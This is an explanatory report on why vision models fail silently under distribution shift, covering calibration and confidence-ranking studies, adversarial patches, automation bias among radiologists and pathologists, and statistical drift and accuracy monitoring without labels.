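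An ensemble's extra computation does not by itself explain the improvement. When Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in a single network, its calibration under strong corruption didn't improve. An ensemble of ten networks needs ten times as much computation per image as a single network, but five networks provided most of the benefit.

Later models need less correction. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families. The best calibrated included vision transformers, which process a picture as a set of patches, and MLP-Mixers, another design without the small sliding filters of older networks. Calibration still worsened as corruptions grew stronger, but more slowly for these two families than for the others. Minderer and colleagues concluded that, for some recent models, losing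 accuracy under shift probably matters more in practice than losing calibration.

In most families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on familiar images but better calibrated on shifted ones. More training images did not improve calibration in the family tested. With temperature scaling, one model had an ECE of 1.85 points whether its initial training used 1.3 million or 300 million images. Minderer and colleagues suspect that network design matters most, though they did not isolate the cause.

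Ovadia and colleagues found that calibration on familiar images usually doesn't predict calibration on shifted ones, while Minderer and colleagues found that the models best calibrated on familiar images were also the best calibrated on several shifted collections. This apparent disagreement is probably because Ovadia and colleagues compared ways of improving confidence estimates, while Minderer and colleagues compared network designs. A buyer can therefore learn something from comparing the calibration of two designs on a standard test, but an engineer who has adjusted a model's confidence on familiar images can't assume that the adjustment will still work at a new site.

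### Can confidence pick out the wrong answers?

Someone who has to decide which scans to double-check needs confidence that ranks errors low. Bungert and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions, microscope images of cells and CT scans of lung nodules. For each task, they compared nine ways of scoring confidence on familiar images and under several shifts:

- Corruptions included changes in brightness, motion blur, warping and noise.
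- New sources were images from a clinic, a collection or a set of laboratory batches that they had kept out of the training data.
- New kinds of cases were types of skin lesion or lung nodule missing from the training data.

They measured the result with the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the average error rate as a system removes images one by one, starting with the least confident. For the ten-image example, the calculation goes as follows:

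1. With all ten images, the error rate is 3 in 10.
2. Without the image at 50%, which was right, it is 3 in 9.
3. Without the image at 55%, which was wrong, it is 2 in 8.
4. The calculation continues until only the image at 98% is left, with an error rate of zero.

The ten error rates average 21.2%. The average would be 6.5% if the three wrong answers had the lowest confidence, and about 30% if the confidence scores were random. Unlike AUROC, this measure also depends on how many errors the classifier makes, so a high value can come from a weak classifier, poor confidence scores or both.

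In each cell of the table, the first number is for ordinary softmax confidence and the second is for the best of the nine scores in that cell. Lower numbers are better.

| AURC, in % | Familiar images | Corrupted images | New source | New kinds of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 15.3 / 14.4 | 18.6 / 17.9 | 23.1 / 22.1 | not tested |
| Skin lesions | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.9 / 0.9 | 0.8 / 0.8 | 49.3 / 45.5 |
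| Cells | 13.3 / 7.5 | 55.6 / 54.3 | 32.4 / 31.8 | not tested |
| Lung nodules | 6.7 / 4.0 | 8.2 / 7.1 | not tested | 12.1 / 11.5 |

No confidence score reliably prevented silent failures. In eight of the nine cells with shifted images, the best score improved on softmax by at most about 1.3 points. An operator could not count on even that gain, because the best score varied from cell to cell. For new kinds of skin lesions, the result with softmax was about the same as for coin tosses with random confidence.

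The low figures for other skin lesions are encouraging, but all errors count equally in them. If most lesions in a collection are benign, a model can have a very low error rate and still miss a large share of the malignant ones.

Running the network several times with random parts switched off and averaging the softmax results scored best overall, but its advantage over ordinary softmax was never much more than a point. ConfidNet, an add-on that learns to predict whether the classifier's answer is right, did slightly better than softmax on familiar lung scans. On cell images from new batches, it did much worse than softmax, with an AURC of 61.9% against 32.4%.

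The best score could differ even between two shifts of the same type. One score was the best of the nine on skin images from a New York cancer centre but did poorly on images from a hospital in Barcelona. On chest X-rays, switching off random parts of the network helped when the images were too bright and hurt when they were too dark. A hospital therefore can't choose a score from published results alone. It would need to test the scores on labelled images from its own equipment, and even those results might not hold after the next change.

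### Confidence in vision-language models

Tests of vision-language models show a similar weakness. Sui and colleagues also recorded how confident 13 of these models were in each answer, using questions that favoured cases sensitive to corruption. They measured the distance between confidence and correctness, counting a right answer as 100% and a wrong one as 0%. An answer given with 80% confidence is therefore 20 points away if it is right and 80 points away if it is wrong.

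When corruption turned a right answer into a wrong one, this distance grew by an average of 67.9 points. Since the distance can't be negative, the models' average confidence in their new wrong answers was at least 67.9%. Confidence fell by an average of only 1.9 points when the answer stayed right, and by only 0.6 points when it was wrong both before and after corruption. These are averages over models whose confidence scores may not be comparable, and some individual models may behave better.

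In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) tested five models on questions about driving scenes with simulated glare, fog, motion blur and lens obstructions. They calculated AUROC using an uncertainty score that accounts for how much the answer depends on the important parts of the image. The table shows the effect of glare on 1,117 questions about street scenes, such as how many objects of one kind are in view.

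| Clean images → images with glare | Accuracy | ECE, in points | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1% → 29.5% | 49.5 → 63.4 | 67.0% → 60.0% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0% → 29.8% | 54.7 → 63.3 | 63.5% → 55.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5% → 37.2% | 29.5 → 40.4 | 64.7% → 52.1% |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35.3% → 36.4% | 23.8 → 22.0 | 61.6% → 54.9% |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 50.0% → 45.1% | 19.1 → 21.9 | 51.7% → 55.2% |

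Gemma's average confidence apparently hardly changed with glare, even though its accuracy fell by 8.2 points. If the model was overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, which gives 92.7% on clean images and 93.1% with glare. The same calculation gives 93% to 94% for fog, blur and lens obstructions.

Calibration can be misleading. Under glare, DriveFusionQA's accuracy and calibration error (ECE) both looked slightly better, but its AUROC fell by 6.7 points.

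On a second set of 1,000 questions, from French driving theory tests, motion blur lowered Gemma's accuracy only from 55.2% to 53.3%, while the AUROC of its uncertainty score fell from 55.1% to 49.6%. But the score was not useful even on clean images, since 55.1% is close to the 50% expected by chance and the margin of error with 1,000 questions is about 3.6 points either way. The larger losses on the street-scene questions are better evidence that image damage makes such scores less informative.

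Greater accuracy doesn't necessarily make confidence more useful. Mammen and colleagues tried a method that emphasises the parts of an image that seem most relevant to the question. The method raised Alpamayo's accuracy on the driving theory questions by about 7 to 8 points, but worsened its AUROC and calibration.

### Missing boxes and misplaced boxes

Some vision-language models can locate an object as well as describe it, and many of them return a bounding box without a confidence score. Without a score, other software may detect that a box is missing, but it can't easily detect that one is in the wrong place.

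In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness in the Edge VLM*, Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) studied this difference by testing six object detectors and five small vision-language models with adversarial patches. The models had to find the one person in each image, who was partly covered by a patch. Covering part of a person can itself cause a model to miss them, so the researchers counted only images in which the model still found the person behind a plain grey square.

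The researchers separated failures where the model drew no box from those where it drew a box in the wrong place, either on the patch or elsewhere. The table shows both as percentages of the counted images. The familiar images came from the same collections they used to prepare the patches, and the street scenes came from cameras on Waymo's cars.

| Model | Familiar images: no box | Familiar images: misplaced box | Street scenes: no box | Street scenes: misplaced box |
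|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s (detector) | 72.8 | 5.5 | 81.5 | 4.6 |
| GDINO-Tiny (detector) | 49.4 | 14.2 | 8.8 | 53.3 |
| InternVL3-2B (VLM) | 56.7 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 30.8 |
| PaliGemma 2-3B (VLM) | 53.4 | 1.9 | 8.9 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B (VLM) | 0.0 | 20.2 | 0.0 | 39.7 |

InternVL3-2B failed on 57.7% of the familiar images and 35.4% of the street scenes. The failure rate fell because the share of images with a missing box dropped from 56.7% to 4.6%, but the share with a misplaced box rose from 1.0% to 30.8%.

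Much of the difference between the vision-language models seems to come from how they format their answers. InternVL3 and PaliGemma begin each box with a special marker, so without the marker there is no box. Qwen3-VL writes the coordinates as ordinary text and returned a box every time, so the presence of a box didn't show whether it had found the person.

A misplaced box can also corrupt later calculations. Some systems use the height of the box to estimate a person's distance, since people look smaller when they are farther away. If the box surrounds only the patch and is a third as tall as the person, the system will estimate three times the true distance.

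The exact figures are uncertain. The street-scene result for InternVL3-2B rests on 305 of 999 images, because the model was poor at finding people in the others. Even without a patch, it found only 27.6% of the people in street scenes. On familiar images, its failure rate ranged from 28.0% to 57.7% depending on the wording of the request, though missing boxes were always the main failure. Liang and colleagues added the patches digitally and assumed an attacker with full access to the model, so the study doesn't show how well a printed patch would work in front of a real camera.

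Liang and colleagues describe missing boxes as failures that other software can detect, but this is true only if that software has information suggesting that a person is present. In their test, every image contained a person. A security system might also have an earlier video frame showing that someone is in the room. A car's software usually has no such information on an ordinary street, so a missing box there can go as unnoticed as a misplaced one.

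## Why do the people using the system not notice?

People often fail to notice a vision model's errors because the images look normal, the average accuracy hardly changes, the right answers arrive late or never, and people tend to accept what the software suggests. Experience weakens this last tendency but does not eliminate it. In one experiment, radiologists with an average of more than 15 years of practice classified 82% of mammograms correctly when an AI suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong.

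### The image looks normal

In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) tested whether radiologists could spot doctored mammograms. They trained one network to detect breast cancer and two others to alter its test images, either by removing signs of cancer or by adding them to healthy breasts. Most adversarial attacks make tiny pixel changes, but these edits changed how the tissue looks to a radiologist. The altered images fooled the detector in 251 (69.1%) of the 363 cases it had originally classified correctly. Removing a cancer worked for 42 of 44 images, and adding one worked for 209 of 319.

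Five breast radiologists then judged whether each of 436 images was real or fake. Half were fake. Afterwards the radiologists studied 100 real images next to their fake versions, with a third image showing the difference, and repeated the test on 440 new images.

| Years of experience | Fakes spotted | Real images recognised | Fakes spotted after training | Real images recognised after training |
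|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 29% | 94% | 30% | 85% |
| 13 | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 | 35% | 100% | 51% | 97% |
| 7 | 71% | 94% | 70% | 95% |
| Under 1 | 44% | 61% | 27% | 65% |

The radiologist with 13 years of experience spotted more fakes after the training but also mistook half of the real images for fakes, so her overall score didn't improve. The least experienced radiologist then scored slightly below chance. Only the radiologist with seven years of experience did well on both real and fake images.

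These radiologists were looking for fakes, which they wouldn't normally do in a clinic. But they didn't have patient notes or earlier scans, and those might have helped them spot some of the fakes.

Zhou and colleagues argue that errors caused by invisible perturbations should be easier for an expert to catch, because the expert can still see what the image really shows. If a mammogram shows an obvious tumour and the software reports a healthy breast, the radiologist can see that the answer is wrong without knowing why. This works only if someone who can do the task alone looks at the image, so it fails when the software decides which images a person opens.

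People respond to tiny perturbations, but far too weakly to use them as a warning. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two nearly identical versions of a photograph. For example, the photograph might show an omelette, with one version altered to make neural networks favour "cat" and the other to make them favour "truck". Participants had unlimited time to choose the version that looked more like a cat.

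When pixel values changed by at most 2 steps, the 389 participants made the choice the perturbation favoured in 52% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A neural network that was not used to compute the changes made that choice in 85.3% of trials. When people only had to say what an altered picture showed, they made few errors even with changes of 16 steps.

Earlier work disagreed about how much people share the networks' errors. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) argued that people can often work out which label a network would give. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović and colleagues (2020) found that agreement dropped to near chance once they controlled for the choice of images and answers.

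Experts can miss even a large change when their attention is elsewhere. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (2026) describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The last scan contained a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and about 83% of the radiologists missed it. Someone checking the boxes a model has drawn could similarly miss an object that has no box.

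### The average hides the loss

An operator who can't see individual errors could still monitor the model's overall accuracy, but a severe loss on a small share of images barely changes it. Suppose a model is right on 95% of images. A new clinic then joins and supplies 5% of the images, and the model is right on only 55% of those. Overall accuracy becomes 0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 55% = 93%. The error rate for the new clinic's patients is 45%, nine times the usual rate, but the operator sees the overall error rate rise only from 5% to 7%.

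If a model's error rate rises from 5% to 7%, an expert who checks 100 randomly chosen images a week will find 7 errors on average instead of 5. But a model that hasn't changed would also make 7 or more errors in 23% of weeks by chance.

To keep false alarms below 5%, the operator would have to raise an alarm only in weeks with at least 10 errors. After the new clinic joins, only 16% of weeks reach that number. In 29% of weeks the expert finds five errors or fewer, so the model looks at least as good as it did before.

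A larger sample reduces the role of chance. The usual formula for the number of images is:

n = ((1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.842 × √(0.07 × 0.93)) / 0.02)² ≈ 820

The two square roots measure how much the results vary by chance before and after the change, and 0.02 is the rise in the error rate. The factor 1.645 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size. In 820 images, the operator would expect 41 errors from the unchanged model and about 57 from the worse one, and would raise the alarm at about 52. The operator would need about eight weeks to check that many images at 100 a week.

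The number grows quickly as the affected group gets smaller:

| Share of images from the new clinic | Overall accuracy | Images to check | Time at 100 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 87.0% | about 65 | less than a week |
| 10% | 91.0% | about 225 | 2 to 3 weeks |
| 5% | 93.0% | about 820 | 8 weeks |
| 1% | 94.6% | about 19,000 | more than 3 years |

Checking each clinic separately takes far fewer images. Ten from the new clinic are enough if the operator raises an alarm when the model gets three or more wrong. At its usual accuracy, the model would make that many errors only about 1% of the time, but at 55% accuracy it would do so 90% of the time. The weekly sample of 100 already includes about five images from the new clinic, so two weeks of samples would provide the ten, as long as someone records which clinic each image came from.

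It is hard to know how to divide the images. The loss might affect one clinic, one scanner, one version of its software or pictures taken at night, and each extra comparison raises the risk of a false alarm. In the Scottish breast-screening study, researchers found the cause by looking at each machine separately.

### The right answer comes late or never

These calculations assume that an expert can tell immediately whether the model was right. In breast screening, an expert can often detect an error only if the software has recalled a healthy woman, because further tests will reveal the false alarm. When it clears a woman who has cancer, no further tests follow to reveal the mistake.

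Zhou and colleagues counted women as free of cancer only if they remained so for at least a year after the mammogram. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used a two-year follow-up. By these standards, a hospital whose software began to miss cancers would have to wait one or two years for a full count of the missed cases. A second radiologist could reread the images sooner but might miss the same faint tumours. Some software avoids the wait by looking for changes in the images.

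In surveillance, users may never learn the right answer. In a hypothetical example, software searches 10,000 aerial photographs for vehicles, and 100 of them contain one. After snow falls, the software misses more of those 100. Analysts open only the photographs it marks, so they don't see the ones it misses.

| | Before the snow | After the snow |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs marked correctly | 90 | 45 |
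| False alarms | 30 | 15 |
| Share of marked photographs that contain a vehicle | 75% | 75% |
| Photographs with a missed vehicle | 10 | 55 |

The analysts can't see the last row. The share of correct alarms is the same as before, and the fall in the number of alarms could mean that fewer vehicles are around. To discover the problem, analysts would have to open photographs that the software had not marked, about 180 on average to find one missed vehicle.

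If an organisation avoids the delay by treating the user's final decision as the right answer, it may overestimate the model's accuracy, because users who have seen the model's output may repeat its errors.

### People go along with the output

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output and discount evidence against it. It can make people act on a wrong suggestion or overlook something because the software didn't flag it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an older study in which wrong prompts from detection software led readers to miss cancers they had found on their own.

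In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to sort mammograms into BI-RADS categories, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
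|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The study's design resembles a silent failure, because a system with a perfect record dropped to 70% accuracy without any warning. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI system was simulated. The system's error rate was also high, but that gave the radiologists more chances to become suspicious, so it isn't clear that the study overstates the problem. A wrong BI-RADS category also doesn't necessarily mean a missed cancer.

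A smaller 2025 study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, found a sharper difference between beginners and experts. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) with and without AI. In some scans, the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of these scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23.3% with it. The share fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the result for the middle group could be due to chance.

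Software can also sway people who estimate a quantity instead of choosing a category. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate. AI support made them more accurate overall. But they also abandoned correct estimates for wrong ones after seeing inaccurate AI output, at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

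A common measure of such influence is the weight of advice, which is the change in a person's estimate divided by the distance between the first estimate and the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 40%, the AI estimates 60% and the pathologist settles on 50%, the weight given to the AI's estimate is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate.

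Moving halfway towards a second, independent estimate makes sense when both are about equally accurate, because their errors partly cancel out. The experts' willingness to adjust therefore probably explains both the better average and the new errors. If the AI gets worse and the experts keep giving it the same weight, the benefit shrinks and the errors grow.

In a larger trial, reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists diagnosed 658 cases with and without AI, with four weeks between the two readings. AI raised their accuracy from 83.2% to 91.7%. It displayed a wrong prediction in 120 of the 5,264 AI-assisted readings, and in 93 of those (77.5%) the pathologist's final diagnosis matched it. It is hard to tell how many of these matches were deference, because a pathologist could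 have made the same mistake without AI.

That looks like the result for mammograms, but in 81 of the 93 wrong readings, the same pathologist had also been wrong about the case without AI. Only 12 diagnoses changed from right to wrong, and some of those might have changed on a second reading anyway. Still, the pathologists were right without AI in at most 39 of the 120 readings, so at least 31% of their correct diagnoses changed to wrong ones when the AI was wrong.

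The 81 shared errors also matter for silent failure. If the software tends to fail on cases that people also find difficult, a person checking its output will miss many of its errors even without deferring to the software. A hospital that treated the final diagnosis as ground truth would have noticed a disagreement in only 27 of the 120 wrong predictions.

People defer to advice from other people as well as from machines. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice but some of it was labeled as coming from AI. Wrong advice made doctors less accurate whether or not it had the AI label.

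Warning users may not be enough either. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026), clinicians who read chest X-rays followed wrong AI advice even after learning that the system was unreliable. He, Bharos and Gadiraju note in *Debugging as an Intervention to Facilitate Appropriate Reliance on AI Systems* that users also cannot rely on a model's test accuracy once the data shift.

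### When people do catch errors

People notice errors they can check by looking, especially if the errors create work. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (2026) surveyed 65 radiologists about software that flags bleeding in the brain. Only 18.5% agreed that false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable. A false alarm makes the radiologist look again and find no blood, but a missed bleed produces no alert.

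About half of the same radiologists (50.8%) agreed that they trusted the software when it matched their own reading, but only 3.1% agreed that they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. These self-reports may not match what radiologists do, since many in the mammography experiment followed wrong suggestions.

Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people who don't learn how well a model performs judge it by whether it agrees with them when they feel sure. If a shift affects only difficult images, the model still agrees with them on the easy ones, so they have no reason to trust it less as its accuracy gradually falls.

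Agreement with the AI can also make people more confident without looking more closely at the image. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents could revise their readings after seeing AI output. When they changed their confidence but not the category, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment.

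Feedback on errors should help people learn when to distrust a model, but it requires ground truth, so people get the least feedback where silent failures last longest. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release about the study by Dratsch and colleagues, suggests other safeguards, such as making users feel accountable for their decisions and showing them the model's confidence. Showing confidence would help only with errors the model makes with low confidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that automation bias seems to vary with accountability, the task and the interface.

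People who make a judgment before seeing the output have something to compare it with. Rosbach and colleagues found that experts with more experience, or more confidence in their unaided estimates, relied less on the AI. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI result and the final decision. A hospital could then count how often clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI result, and how often they corrected a wrong one. This recommendation is untested and doesn't suit every job. A driver, for example, can't write down a first reading and may depend on an alert from the car.

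Greater suspicion can also cause errors. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (2024), a joint statement by five radiology societies, describes algorithmic aversion, the opposite of automation bias, in which people reject correct output. This may have done more harm than deference in the lung trial. The pathologists gave a wrong diagnosis more than 300 times when the AI's prediction on the screen was right, and abandoned a right diagnosis for the AI's wrong one 12 times.

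## Can software detect the loss without knowing the right answers?

Software can often detect that a vision model's images have changed, and can sometimes estimate how much accuracy the model has lost, without knowing the correct answer for any new image. But no method works for every kind of change. In about 8,400 tests on satellite images where a model's accuracy had fallen by more than 3 percentage points, a method from 2025 never classified the model as suitable. An older method's accuracy estimates were off by 7 to 18 points on average when photographs showed new varieties of familiar things.

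### The same images with different answers

A program that monitors a vision model without the correct labels has only the new images and the model's outputs. If two situations have the same images and outputs but different correct labels, the program must return the same result for both.

Suppose a simple model calls every mole with an irregular outline malignant and every round one benign. It is right on 90% of 1,000 test images, 180 of which show irregular moles. Then the share of irregular moles rises to half. There are at least two possible explanations:

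| | Test images | New images, if irregular moles are as dangerous as before | New images, if more patients have cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round and benign (model right) | 810 | 494 | 450 |
| Round and malignant (model wrong) | 10 | 6 | 50 |
| Irregular and malignant (model right) | 90 | 250 | 450 |
| Irregular and benign (model wrong) | 90 | 250 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 74.4% | 90% |

In the third column, irregular moles are more common than in the test images, but half of them are still malignant. In the last column, the share of malignant moles rises from 10% to 50%, but malignant and benign moles look the same as before. Researchers call the first case covariate shift and the second label shift. In both cases, the program receives 500 round moles, 500 irregular ones and the same outputs, so it can't tell whether accuracy has dropped by 15.6 points or not at all.

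An engineer who knows which explanation is true can calculate the new accuracy by reweighting the old test images. For covariate shift, each irregular mole in the test set counts 500/180 times and each round one 500/820 times. For label shift, each malignant mole counts five times and each benign one 5/9 times. If neither explanation is true, the accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved that this limit is general. Their argument has three steps:

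1. Suppose the labelled old images and unlabelled new ones are consistent with two different patterns of correct labels.
2. Take a classifier that, wherever the patterns differ, picks the label that is less likely under the first pattern.
3. This classifier makes more errors under the first pattern than under the second, and nothing in the available data shows which pattern is real.

A method that measures accuracy without labels for every classifier needs an assumption that leaves only one possible pattern of labels. With that assumption, an engineer would also know which classifier is best, so the task is in general as hard as finding that classifier. The methods below avoid this limit by making assumptions about the shift or the model, and they fail when those assumptions are wrong.

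### Tests for a change in the images

The least ambitious kind of monitor checks only whether the new images differ from the old ones. Comparing raw pixels works poorly because each image has so many of them, so Rabanser and colleagues tried several ways to condense the images first. The best was to use the model's own outputs:

1. Run the model on a set of familiar images and a set of new ones, and record its confidence in every class, not just the top one.
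2. For each class, compare the two sets of percentages with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. This test finds the level at which the shares of images below it differ most. If 30% of the familiar images and 45% of the new ones have less than 20% confidence in "cat", the gap at that level is 15 points.
3. Raise an alarm if the gap for any class is too large to be due to chance. With ten classes, each test gets a false-alarm limit of 0.5%, which keeps the total below 5%.

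They tested this on handwritten digits and on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. In different runs, the change affected 10%, 50% or all of the new images. The table shows how often the test detected it:

| Change | 100 new images | 1,000 new images | 10,000 new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight noise | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| Strong noise | 63% | 87% | 100% |
| Large rotations, shifts and zooms | 70% | 97% | 100% |
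| Images of one class partly or wholly missing | 7% | 40% | 70% |
| Average of all ten kinds of change | 47% | 70% | 79% |

When the change affected only 10% of the images, the test detected it in 25% of runs with 100 images and 66% of runs with 10,000. A problem limited to one camera out of ten could therefore go unnoticed for a long time.

Sun and Lampert developed a simpler test that needs only the confidence in the predicted class, so it also works with commercial models that provide no other output. When engineers install the system, they record the model's confidence on a set of normal images. The test converts each new confidence score into its rank among the recorded ones. A rank of 0.3 means that 30% of the recorded scores were lower. If nothing has changed, the new ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1. The test measures the largest departure from this even spread.

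The alarm threshold depends on the number of images in the batch, m, and the chosen false-alarm rate, α:

threshold ≈ √(ln(2/α) / (2m))

With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is 16.1 percentage points for 100 images and 5.1 for 1,000. Suppose 36% of the new images have confidence scores in the range that used to hold the lowest 30%. That 6-point gap triggers an alarm in a batch of 1,000 but not in a batch of 100.

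Sun and Lampert tested five ImageNet classifiers on ten kinds of animal that the networks had not learned. With batches of 1,000 images, their test detected all ten kinds every time. An alarm based on low average confidence completely missed four of them: blue whales, bobcats, seals and sheep. It missed the bobcats because the networks were more confident about them than about ordinary ImageNet photographs.

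The test also detected a frozen camera, which sends the same picture repeatedly, from as few as 30 images. This can work even when the picture looks normal, because 30 identical confidence scores in a row are abnormal.

These monitors need batches because one confidence score provides little information. The networks' scores on the unfamiliar animals overlapped so much with their usual scores that any test of a single score would have a detection rate at most 20 percentage points above its false-alarm rate. A test that falsely flagged 1% of normal images would flag at most 21% of the unfamiliar ones.

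### Harmless alarms and harmful silence

Drift tests also raise alarms for harmless changes. Rabanser and colleagues found an example in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits that researchers had assumed was randomly divided into training and test images. Their test raised an alarm because the sixes in the training set leaned slightly further to the right than those in the test set, although classifiers could read both equally well.

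In a collection of 100 objects photographed from all sides, a test detected a difference between pictures taken from 0 to 175 degrees and those from 180 to 355 degrees. But a classifier trained on the first half was just as accurate on the second.

Larger batches make alarms about harmless changes more common. With enough images, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test will detect any difference in the scores, however small. Sun and Lampert consider this a shortcoming because operators only want to hear about relevant changes. Even when nothing has changed, an hourly test with a false-alarm rate of 1% raises a false alarm about once every four days. Sun and Lampert cite research showing that people who receive too many false alarms start to ignore them or switch off the system.

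Drift tests can also miss a failing model. NASNetALarge, the most accurate of the five networks, had unusual confidence scores when 60% of the pixels in each picture were randomly black or white, and the test could detect the damage from batches of 30 images. At 80%, the test needed 1,000 images because the network classified the noise as a window screen with high confidence, which made its scores look almost normal again.

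In that case, a monitor could have detected that every picture received the same label. Sun and Lampert tried a test that compared how often the networks predicted each label, but it raised far too many false alarms, probably because even a large batch contains few images for each of 1,000 classes.

Monitoring can also miss a shift that affects only a small share of a model's images. In the earlier example, a new clinic supplies 5% of the images. Suppose its confidence scores differ from the usual ones by 20 points on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov measure. Across all clinics, the difference is 5% of that, or one point, and the threshold falls that low only for a batch of about 26,000 images. Testing the new clinic separately would require fewer than 100.

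In the Scottish breast-screening records, the share of women above the AI program's fixed threshold rose by more than 10 percentage points after the software upgrade, so the gap between its scores before and after was at least that large. For a batch of 300 women, a drift test raises an alarm at a gap of 9.3 points. Running the test on each machine would probably have detected the change within weeks, if the machine screened that many women in that time.

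But the alarm would not have shown whether the images had changed or more women had cancer, the same ambiguity as with the moles. The evidence against a rise in cancer came from the human readers, whose recall rate had hardly changed.

Rabanser and colleagues proposed a way to separate harmful from harmless shifts using a few labels. They trained a second classifier to tell new images from old ones, then obtained correct labels for the images it classified as new with the highest confidence. If the original model did badly on those images, they treated the shift as harmful. This required labels for 0.1% to 1% of the images in the sample. However, the most unusual images may also be the hardest, so the model can be less accurate on them than on the rest.

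### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A more useful monitor would estimate the model's accuracy on the new images. The obvious estimate is the model's average confidence, but this is too high if the model is overconfident. Garg and colleagues use a threshold instead:

1. Run the model on labelled images from the original source and measure its error rate.
2. Find the confidence threshold at which the share of images below it equals the error rate.
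3. Run the model on the new, unlabelled images.
4. Take the share of those images below the same threshold as the new error rate.

In the earlier example, the model got three of the ten labelled images wrong, so the threshold has to be above exactly three of the confidence scores. The three lowest scores were 60, 55 and 50%, and the next was 65%, so a threshold of 62% would work. On ten new images the scores are 97, 93, 91, 80, 66, 61, 58, 52, 49 and 45%. Five are below 62%, so the estimated accuracy is 50%. The average confidence on these images is 69%.

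The threshold does not identify which answers are wrong. In the labelled set, the model was right on two of the three images below the threshold and wrong on two of the seven above it. The estimate was still correct because these mistakes cancelled out. The method assumes they will cancel out again on the new images, and its estimate will be correct only if they do.

Garg and colleagues compared the method with average confidence and with a third approach. The third approach trains two networks in the same way from different random starting points and uses the share of images on which they disagree as the estimated error rate. The table gives the average absolute difference between estimated and true accuracy for one network design, after temperature scaling where it makes a difference.

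| Average error of the estimate, in points | Average confidence | Disagreement of two networks | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, new image collections | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, simulated corruptions | 8.5 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Microscope images of cells | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| New varieties of living things | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| New varieties of objects | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

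The threshold column is for a version that uses entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its percentages over the classes. A version that uses only the highest percentage did better on corrupted ImageNet photographs, with an error of 2.5 points, but worse on new varieties.

In the last two rows, the classes are broad and the new images show kinds of things that were missing from the training data, as would happen if a model were trained on some dog breeds and tested on others. An estimate that is off by 11 or 18 points is of little use to an operator trying to detect a 5-point loss. The threshold method was still the most accurate of the three, but an operator without labels would not know that its estimate was much less reliable here than for new ImageNet collections.

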